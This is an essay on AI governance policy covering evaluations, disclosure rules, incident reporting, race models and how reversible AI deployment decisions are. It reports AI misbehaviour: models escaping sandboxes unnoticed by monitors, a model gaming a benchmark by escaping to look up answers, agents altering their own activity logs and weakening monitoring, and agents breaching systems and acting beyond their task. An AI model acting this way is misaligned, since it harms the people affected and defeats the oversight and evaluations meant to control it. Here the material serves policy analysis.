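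AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release with its safeguards switched off, and it refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to leave the most weakly protected sandbox, it got out unnoticed 45% of the time, or in about one in six of all runs. Earlier models escaped unnoticed in fewer than 15% of their attempts. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment measured their ability to escape, not how often they would try to in ordinary use.

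In 96% of runs in another pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence from a year and a half earlier, covering models available up to mid-2025. It judged it "weakly implausible" that those models had situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and what situation they are in. The two findings may concern different things, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested without knowing much about itself. But a regulator who relied on the older studies would have worried too little about models recognising a test.

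This makes false assurance the most serious objection to evaluations. If harmful models behave well whenever they notice a test, the share the test catches might fall from 80% to 20%. At even odds, releasing whatever passes would then be worth −0.3 on average. A government that knew this would ignore the test, but one that still trusted it would do worse than if it had no test and released nothing. In this example, the test has to catch more than 25% of harmful models to be worth anything. Researchers can estimate the share it catches by deliberately building faulty models and counting how many it finds, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

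### What companies have to disclose

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments require AI companies both to publish information and to report confidentially to officials. Academics, campaigners and competitors can check what is published, while confidential reports can include details that would be commercially damaging or dangerous to publish.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require companies that build frontier models to publish how they deal with severe risks, much like the safety policies that the leading companies were already publishing voluntarily. The European Union's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with its AI Act, requires considerably more detail. Companies must write a framework describing how they reduce risk and a separate report on how each model complies with that framework. They must sometimes send these documents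 to the regulator, the European AI Office.

Winter and Bullock think rules like these cost companies very little. Their best example is a federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. It would have required about five companies to email the Bureau of Industry and Security every few months with their safety test results and a description of how they protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often, but no company objected to the basic idea.

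Sending an email takes little effort for a company that has already done the testing. A company that hasn't would also have to pay for the tests, and one that had to publish too much could give away trade secrets. Winter and Bullock, who support the laws, base their view of the burden on judgement and did not measure it. Still, a company that already writes a safety policy would probably lose little by having to publish it if AI turns out well, so these rules look like a low-burden precaution in case it doesn't.

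They go too far when they argue that governments should spend almost without limit on keeping their options open. They think a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would still be worth the money if it had a 5% chance of improving how transformative AI turns out. This may be true of some measures, but a report that no official would ever act on has no value, however high the stakes, and it takes up time that people could use to read a better one.

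A published safety policy passes this test only if someone compares it with what the company does. Customers might switch to a competitor, or legislators might notice that every company had left out the same danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, calls this approach "trust but verify". It recommends legal protection for independent researchers who test models, so the public doesn't have to rely on the companies' own accounts. Winter and Bullock would add outside auditors.

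The rules also have to cover the right companies. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Officials would have learned nothing about such a model under the bill. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update the definition, since amending a law can take many months.

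### Protecting people who report a danger

Employees can tell the government things that a company leaves out of its reports. Existing California law protects people who report violations of the law. This isn't enough for AI, because a company can create a serious danger without breaking the law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning.

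SB 53 also protects employees who disclose a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might not be covered. A federal bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who tells the appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The EU has protected people who report AI Act violations since August 2026, but it generally doesn't protect those who report dangers that don't violate EU law.

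Whistleblower protection requires little more of companies than that they refrain from punishing people who report problems. Winter and Bullock expect some extra spending on frivolous lawsuits from former employees. The protection helps most when a company has a reason to hide something, which is when its official reports are least useful. It may therefore do more good for the burden it imposes than requiring companies to report more about themselves.

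### Learning from incidents

Hospitals and airlines report accidents so that others can avoid them, and Bommasani and colleagues recommended a similar system for AI. Some companies already publish incidents voluntarily. *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A forum post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), links to OpenAI's brief report of another incident, a breach on 19 July that targeted OpenAI's own research infrastructure during an evaluation. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of its internal systems, though 凤凰网 reports that METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with their written reasoning.

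Other developers can learn from these cases what to look for. But OpenAI decides which ones to publish, and a list of 19 doesn't show how common misbehaviour is without the number of tasks its agents completed normally. If the list grows to 40, either the agents have got worse or OpenAI has got better at catching them. The numbers would be easier to compare if developers had to report every incident, using a common definition.

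Information is also more useful when it arrives early. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't find out until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November, reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For three months officials couldn't close the gap the agent had used, check other portals for the same weakness or decide whether to warn patients. A report in September could still influence new rules, but it was too late for those decisions.

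The clearest example of an incident changing a decision comes from AISI. In August it disclosed that agents given internet access to make one of its cyber tests realistic had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its work around the end of September. The incident also shows that testing can do harm, so the risks of a realistic test include the damage if the model gets out.

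### Could any discovery bring optimists and pessimists together?

If people disagree about the danger, it makes sense to look first for the facts most likely to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to identify these facts in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, including experts worried about AI and forecasters who weren't. The worried group gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and estimated how much each answer would change their forecasts.

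One leading question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. But even one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

The expected change is so small for a mathematical reason. People who expect new evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now, so each side can expect the gap to narrow only if the other side moves. Suppose a pessimist at 20% would move to 26% if the answer were yes and to 17% if it were no, and thinks yes is one-third likely. The pessimist's estimate would still average 20%. Suppose also that a sceptic at 0.1% would rise to 1% after a yes and fall to about 0.05% after a no, and thinks yes is only 5% likely. The pessimist would then expect the gap to narrow by less than 0.3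 points. The sceptic would expect the pessimist to come down to about 17.5%, which would narrow the gap by about 2.5 points.

The question about AI copying itself stays open until 2030. Uuk and colleagues found two early studies with opposite results and rated the evidence "speculative".

METR did answer a related question in November, when it estimated how much faster Anthropic was making progress. It considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible. Even so, the estimate changed the views of Lifland and colleagues, who already expected AI to advance quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had expected something similar and hardly changed his view. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wondered why so many people were surprised, including METR's own staff. Naam published his sceptical article two weeks later. So the evidence changed some people's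 views a lot, but it doesn't seem to have brought the two sides much closer.

People can use a finding without agreeing about the long-term danger. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. A company that sets such a threshold in advance tells everyone which measurement should affect its behaviour, whatever they think about the chance of extinction. Sarma and colleagues point out that telling officials an event is 20% likely doesn't help them much, because they need to know how a particular policy would change that figure.

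### Secrets and tests that help developers

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and interviews for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to remove confidential information. METR disclosed in the report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other AI developers.

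If that is true, publication could have done harm, because every competitor could use information about how to make AI advance faster. But the public couldn't check the strongest part of METR's case. Dprkay redrew METR's public graph in several ways and found that the data also fitted a jump in ability when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a more moderate acceleration. Readers couldn't tell whether the unpublished evidence ruled this out.

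A confidential report to the government would avoid much of this problem. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full assessment, and a regular reporting duty would give officials such information without a subpoena. But spies and competitors would want to steal the reports. Winter and Bullock think state governments generally can't keep such material secure, so they would leave confidential reporting to the federal government. The same caution applies to the results of dangerous tests. A regulator needs to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but publishing the instructions that got the model to help would aid people who want to make one.

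A hard benchmark can also help developers improve a model faster by giving them a target and a way to measure its weaknesses. Keeping the questions secret limits this but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Tests of a model's safeguards are less likely to speed up AI progress than tests of its research ability, though developers could still train a model to pass the safeguard tests without making it safer.

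### When asking for evidence becomes a way to delay

Uuk and his colleagues assessed 19 studies of whether AI systems might escape human control, checking whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it and applied outside the laboratory. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI. They rated the evidence for most of the dangerous properties, such as deception and self-preservation, as "weakly plausible", meaning that it pointed towards the property but had serious weaknesses, not that the property was unlikely. They thought their selection probably favoured studies with striking results, so the weak rating wasn't due to leaving out the most alarming work.

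None of the studies gave good evidence that its results would apply in the real world. For the most dangerous properties, this may be impossible to fix. Researchers can't responsibly let a model try to take over real computers to find out whether it would succeed, and AISI's accident shows how a realistic test can go wrong. If a government refuses to act without such proof, no responsible experiment could change its decision, so by the rule above, further tests are worth nothing to it. Calling for more research would then postpone the decision indefinitely.

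Bommasani and colleagues recommend using a wider range of evidence, including simulations, deliberate attempts to make models fail and comparisons with other industries. They point out that a policy based only on observed harms would come too late for some risks. Uuk and colleagues conclude that weak evidence is "not grounds for inaction" and recommend steady investment in better tests. Weak evidence doesn't justify every precaution, though, since a burdensome restriction still requires a higher chance of catastrophe to justify it than a light one does. A government can guard against both acting too late and restricting too readily by announcing before a test which result would lead it to act, and by setting a date to decide with whatever evidence it has.

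## Which preparations let governments act well later?

A warning about AI is of little use to a government that has nobody to interpret it and no legal power to respond. Winter and Bullock want governments to build up both now, while leaving most restrictions on AI until the need for them is clear. They call this strategy "radical optionality", and it rests on four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
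2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and dangers it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology will reject the first assumption. Winter and Bullock defend the third by pointing to nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private buyers should be free to own. The fourth matters most, because someone can accept the other three and still conclude that governments should do nothing yet.

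### Putting off rules and putting off preparation

Rinehart (2025) uses real-options theory in *The Value of Waiting* to argue against passing AI bills for now. A regulator who can act today or later holds an option, and passing a hasty law gives it up. When technology develops faster than the law, he thinks it is often better to see where problems arise than to rush to close the gap. In the meantime, agencies can bring consumer-protection cases or recall products, and he counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on AI.

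Winter and Bullock agree with much of this. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made largely obsolete almost at once. The disagreement is about whether governments that wait without preparing will still be able to act well later. A company can hire builders after it decides to build, but a government may not be able to find AI experts, set up secure testing and draft competent rules in the weeks after a warning. Rinehart also argues that detecting existential risks matters more than preventing them, which is a reason to hire people who can detect them.

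Suppose the good and bad cases are equally likely, and a warning will show which one is coming. A strict rule saves 20 units in the bad case and loses 10 in the good one. It works only if the government has already spent 1 unit on the institutions to run it.

| What the government does now | Enough time to build after the warning | Too little time |
|---|---|---|
| Builds institutions and imposes the rule | 4 | 4 |
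| Builds institutions only | 9 | 9 |
| Neither | 9.5 | 0 |

Delaying the rule gains 5 points, but delaying the institutions gains at most half a point and may lose 9. That second delay makes sense only if the government is about 95% sure it will have time to build the institutions later. Winter and Bullock infer the long lead times from what the work involves and don't measure them, but the government doesn't need to be certain of them to justify starting now.

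The result also depends on preparation costing little. If the institutions cost 5, waiting is better whenever the government is more than two-thirds sure it has time. Winter and Bullock say that their measures would barely burden companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. They set almost no limit on that cost, or on the effort and political capital to be used, and the second is harder to accept. By their own count, Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. An AI bill has to compete with other bills to be among the few that pass, so a government should first do what it can without new legislation.

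### Hiring before a crisis

Expert staff are probably the hardest thing to improvise. AI companies can pay many times a government salary, and both the United States and the European Union are struggling to fill important AI posts. According to Bullock (2026), Britain's AISI receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although Britain has a much smaller economy and AI industry.

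In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it post staff inside AI companies. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, had earlier proposed that budget along with a staff of 184. They looked for measures that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research. Hiring fits this well because, if AI turns out to be safe, the same people can help agencies choose AI systems, find security flaws and check suppliers' claims.

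Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. A reserve costs little while idle, but many of its members would work for the companies whose models had caused the emergency. Permanent staff are more expensive but have fewer conflicts of interest.

Funding experts doesn't guarantee that they will be free to give unwelcome advice. One reader replied to Bullock that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry. The president can now remove its members at will, and the reader doubted that such an agency could build an expert staff. A government can also spend years assembling a team and then dismiss it in a week. Spreading expertise across several agencies, universities and independent testers makes such a dismissal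 less damaging.

### Definitions that officials can update

California's SB 1047 had a $100 million threshold that DeepSeek's cheap model would have made obsolete within months. The earliest drafts instead had a definition that was easier to update. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the threshold to assure start-ups that the law would cover only very large businesses. But the fixed figure also protected small companies from a regulator who might later decide to include them.

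A law can offer some of both, for example by permanently exempting companies below a certain size and letting a regulator decide which larger ones to cover. Winter and Bullock accept that unelected officials shouldn't have unlimited power to redefine a law, and would limit what legislators delegate to them.

The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches less helpfully. It largely lets the European AI Office decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", but it fixes the rule that obligations apply to models rather than to the companies that make them. Developers who modify a model therefore often can't tell whether they have created a new one with its own obligations.

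### If-then rules

An if-then rule takes effect only when a stated event happens. Companies know in advance what to expect, and if the event never happens, the rule restricts nobody. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends such rules because they remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up. A new ability or a pattern of incidents would automatically trigger tighter access, independent review, more human oversight or a suspension. Institutions would also review their arrangements every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the proposal.

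Choosing which event should trigger a response is difficult. Fist and colleagues give these examples: an AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, someone uses AI to make an effective biological weapon with cheap equipment, or misaligned systems cause more than a set amount of harm. The last would trigger a response only after the damage. An earlier sign, such as an AI system's score on a test of biological knowledge, leaves more time to act but will produce more false alarms.

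The response needs as much thought as the trigger. Fist and colleagues propose moving researchers and computing power to safety work, stronger defences and wider use of existing AI if automated AI research becomes too dangerous. They report that the government and the companies have not agreed on guidelines for this situation. Any guidelines would have to cover the "dramatic acceleration" that Cotra thinks Anthropic appears to have reached.

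Governments that haven't planned a response have to improvise one. After Anthropic released Claude Fable in 2026, the US government restricted its deployment. Fist and colleagues think the restriction might have been unnecessary if organisations had already secured their software and been able to fix newly found flaws quickly.

An automatic response avoids delay but could halt useful work because of a faulty test. If officials have to approve every response, they may hesitate until it is too late. A short automatic hold that lapses unless officials renew it would limit both mistakes. In the good case, a false alarm would then delay progress by weeks rather than years.

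### Leaving room for state laws

Congress can limit governments' later options for regulating AI by overriding state laws before it has a replacement. In June 2025 it considered a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The period was later reduced to five years, with some exemptions, and the Senate then removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock point out that a federal replacement was unlikely to follow soon, and that the ban would have been hard to reverse because Congress passes so few laws.

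Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, support this worry. They report low expectations that the federal government will adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks in the next five to ten years, and suggest focusing on promising measures that don't need federal involvement.

Opponents of state AI laws argue that fifty sets of rules could burden companies for little benefit. Rinehart thinks hasty state laws could leave people worse off than none, and that speculative risks are a federal matter. Winter and Bullock would also prefer one national set of rules eventually, but they think the patchwork of state rules is almost entirely hypothetical so far. They recommend that Congress override each kind of state rule in the same bill that creates the federal version, so that states keep their rules until something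 replaces them. Congress could still strike down a harmful rule at any time. This approach would do little harm if transformative AI turns out well, as long as states don't pass conflicting laws in the meantime.

### When a rival won't wait

A government can prepare well and still find that slowing down does no good. In the earlier two-period example, waiting lost its value once a competitor would deploy the same system anyway. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that two countries racing to build AGI are in this position no matter how bad the possible catastrophe is.

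In Tan's model, the first country to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and creates a prize *V*, of which the slower country gets a share *S*. Otherwise, both countries are ruined, at a cost of *D* to each. On average, going first is worth

(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

and going second is worth

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a country compares them. Going first is better by

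(1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe and the winner takes everything.

| Cost of ruin to each country | Going first | Going second | Advantage of going first | If nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −960 | −1,000 | 40 | 0 |

Each country would lose heavily by deploying, but it would lose 40 more by letting its rival deploy first. If ruin means a loss of 200, the countries will race for any prize above 20. Deployment is worthwhile for the winner only if the prize is above 220, and for the two countries together only if it is above 420. Tan calls the range from 20 to 220 the "suicide region". A loss ten times as large would raise the top of this range to 2,020 without changing the prize at which the countries start to race.

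The pressure to race grows if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If a country thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, the advantage of going first grows by a tenth of *D*, the loss from ruin. That adds 20 when *D* is 200 and 200 when *D* is 2,000, so the countries most afraid of a catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the rewards.

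The assumption that the winner takes everything is doubtful. If the slower country got 40% of the prize in this example, the advantage of going first would vanish. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones, and expect dangerous abilities to spread eventually even if that gap widens. An eight-month lead doesn't look like permanent dominance, although it could be decisive if the leader's AI were rapidly improving itself. Some benefits can also be shared in full, as when a drug invented in one country treats patients in the other. Such benefits give neither country a reason to race, because that reason comes only from the difference between winning and losing.

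Tan's result depends even more on the assumption that somebody will deploy. The table's last column shows that both countries would be better off if nobody did. Suppose a country thinks its rival might hold back permanently if it does so too. Holding back is then better if the chance of this is above 40% with ruin at 200, or above 4% with ruin at 2,000. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal once there is any real doubt about whether the rival will deploy.

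### Could both sides hold back?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model that doubt in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but it harms both countries even if only one does it.

Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first. If one accelerates while the other keeps to the normal pace, the slower country has a 20% chance of being first. The table shows one country's average payoff.

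| Shared cost | Both keep to the normal pace | It accelerates alone | Its rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 44 | −4 | 20 |

When the shared cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating no matter what its rival does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. When the cost is 40, neither country gains by breaking an agreement to keep to the normal pace, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. A country should then keep to the normal pace only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will. If the shared cost were 100, it would need to be only 24% sure.

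*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also treats the problem as a lack of trust. It argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that is a reason to race, but it also makes the race likely to cause a war between great powers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends another model of the race to include dangers that accumulate over time, and finds that these too could create conditions for cooperation.

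Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the decision before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way, in which each country assumes the other will accelerate. If he is right that the United States and China are already in such a race, an appeal to shared danger won't be enough. But governments can change what they expect of each other, and the calculation above shows that those expectations may not have to change much.

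Both governments also have to see the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that the governments agree on how large the shared loss would be. If one puts it at 40 and the other at 10, the government with the lower estimate will accelerate anyway, and the other should expect this and do the same. Shared tests and joint research could therefore matter as much as a treaty.

### Changing the rewards

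Tan proposes making AI developers put up a deposit that they would lose if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that the ideal deposit is twice the loss each country would suffer from ruin, which he admits nobody could pay. But in his formula, developers lose the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If they lost it for any uncertified deployment, as his description of the scheme requires, a deposit of just over 40 would remove the advantage of going first in the example above.

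A national regulator could require this deposit from a company, but no authority could force a superpower to hand one over. Tan would pair the deposit with a treaty that shares the winnings, which would give each country less reason to deploy first. But a country that gained the total dominance he describes could ignore the treaty. Sharing is more credible if it starts before anyone has won, for example through joint ownership of data centres.

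*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model with a voluntary scheme that would fund itself from the gains from the race and spend the money on speeding up safety research. A country confident of winning would have little reason to join.

### Preparing for a joint slowdown

An agreement to slow down needs a way to catch cheating, and no method is ready yet. Fist and colleagues say that, even on optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on how one country could check another's use of AI chips without learning its secrets. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of a data centre's work to see whether the results match. They could also use power meters to infer what kind of work the chips are doing. Or an AI system that both sides trusted could examine confidential records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and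 then erase its memory, though the side under inspection might find ways to fool it.

Fist and colleagues want CAISI and the AI industry to develop these methods together. They propose, among other things, a contest in which teams run real AI hardware under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team cheated. A suitable set of hardware might cost tens of millions of dollars. If AI turns out well, companies might use some of the tools to prove to customers what their computers were doing, but most of the money would have gone on insurance that wasn't needed. That insurance could still be worth buying, because the tools could give a country confidence in its rival's restraint. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country with enough of that confidence does better by holding back too when the harm to both countries would be high.

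Verification can also make the end of a race more dangerous. Tan points out that a country that knows its rival is years away has time to be careful, but one that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Inspectors' reports would therefore help most if the two sides had already agreed what would happen when one of them was close to deploying.

Inspectors can check only the data centres they know about. Fist and colleagues propose that the US Commerce Department keep a register of who buys advanced AI chips, and that intelligence agencies look for undeclared data centres abroad. The register would restrict nobody by itself. They also estimate that the computing power needed to train a given model may be falling tenfold a year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in two years and be far easier to hide. A register is therefore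 worth more if it starts soon.

They also recommend tighter export controls, which could help extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. A longer lead would give the United States more time to slow down on its own and more leverage in negotiations. But China would then expect less from finishing second, which in Tan's model is a reason to deploy early, and the longer lead could make trust harder to build. The value of these controls depends more on whether AI turns out well or badly than the value of the register does.

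Governments could begin with the AI dialogue that the United States and China planned for September 2026. Fist and colleagues suggest using it to draw up common guidelines for automated AI research and to discuss which verification methods each side would accept. Common guidelines would have some precedent, since companies from both countries signed the same safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Other countries would eventually have to join. The White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, beyond the reach of inspectors in either China or America.

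Governments lose little by talking if the danger never appears, though either side could use talks to look cooperative while racing ahead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States also prepare for a world in which nobody slows down. They propose making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. These preparations don't depend on another government keeping its word, but a rival may struggle to distinguish some of them from preparations to win.

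### Would governments misuse the capacity?

Critics of radical optionality worry that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them, and Bullock concedes that he can't rule this out. In the example at the start of this section, institutions were worth 9 if the government would have no time to build them later. If having them made the government certain to impose the strict rule even in the good case, they would still be worth 4. But if an unnecessary rule lost 30 instead of 10, the institutions would do more harm than good once the chance of such misuse rose above 60%.

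The risk depends on the measure. A team that tests models can't ban one, and a government would have to decide separately whether to act on the team's results. An if-then rule that suspends development is much closer to a ban. Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to supervise the regulators, which offers less protection when the politicians themselves want to overreach.

Because of that danger, they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, although a government facing a runaway AI system or an engineered pandemic would want such powers. Their example is the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. They think the government appears to have abused powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in contract talks. They suggest barring officials from using AI systems that are too willing to carry out illegal orders. This would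 limit what a government could do with AI, but courts and legislators would still have to enforce the ban against that government.

Flexible rules also give the public less say, because an agency can skip public consultation to act faster and can update a definition without a vote in the legislature. Winter and Bullock answer that an unprepared government is likely to do something even less democratic in a crisis, such as taking over AI development in a secret military project. This is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't justify letting officials skip consultation while there is still time for it. Legislators could hold the public debate now, when they decide which events should trigger a response and how long it can last without their approval.

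## Which decisions about AI can be undone?

Experts and legal powers are little help to a government that discovers a mistake after it has become permanent. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge explained why this happens so often. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it is slow and expensive.

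Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could still have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later generations could see both, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. Wide use makes a technology hard to remove, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, notes that many effects appear only once a technology is in wide use.

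Collingridge thought it was hopeless to forecast a new technology's effects, so he advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct. Mistakes should do little damage and be quick and cheap to find and fix. For AI, this advice gives four questions: how long it would take to notice a mistake, what it would cost to reverse the decision, who could reverse it, and what people would lose in the meantime. The table gives rough answers for five decisions.

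| Decision | Time to notice | Cost to reverse | Who can reverse it | Lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's weights | Often after people have downloaded them | Impossible | Nobody | Whatever harm the copies do |
| Sell access to a model on the developer's computers | Days to months, if the developer monitors use | Low at first, higher once customers depend on it | The developer, or a government with power over it | Harm done before withdrawal |
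| Give access to a few organisations | Longer, because fewer people are using it | Low | The developer | Benefits to everyone left out |
| Replace staff with an AI system | Months to years | High once the staff have left | The employer | Good service during the change back |
| Pass a safety law with no end date | Years, because missed benefits are hard to see | Little money, much political effort | The legislature | Products and treatments that never appear |

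Croy objects that nobody can follow this advice without the forecasts Collingridge had given up on. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, so nobody could have known which kind of car would be cheapest to correct. Making mistakes correctable is also wasteful if they turn out to be small or rare. Collingridge thought people could judge a system's flexibility from the system alone. He was right about some AI decisions, since we can know that a developer can't recall a downloaded copy of a model without predicting what the model will do. But Croy is right that the value of reversibility depends on how bad the mistake might be.

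### Publishing a model or hosting it

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then run a private copy and remove its safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the few protections left, and it is often easy to undo. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still use export controls, but only at the right chokepoints.

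The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its Kimi K3 model at the end of July 2026. In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could change its own copy of the model, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

The benefits of publishing weights are just as permanent. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and rely on it without a provider changing or retiring it. Outside researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires. Open models also put downward pressure on prices. In AISI's tests, the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both always solved. Open release also spreads power, because a company that can cut off criminals' access to its model can do the same to critics,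 or to a hospital in a country that has fallen out with the company's government.

A developer can keep its options open without giving up these benefits by hosting a model first and publishing the weights later, since it can't take the weights back once they are published. So far the gap between hosting and publishing has been short. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its apps on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that another Chinese company, Z.ai, would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

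Governments can use this time too. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights. One or two weeks is enough to run standard tests, but probably not to find problems that appear only when many people use a model in ways the testers didn't think of.

### How much danger does one more open model add?

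A model's marginal risk is the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do without it. OpenAI measured this before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with other open and closed models. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model. Testing a retrained version makes sense because a criminal who downloads the weights can retrain the model too.

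Moonshot tried to lower the marginal risk of K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores from Moonshot's test of how well models exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open | 85.7% |
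| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

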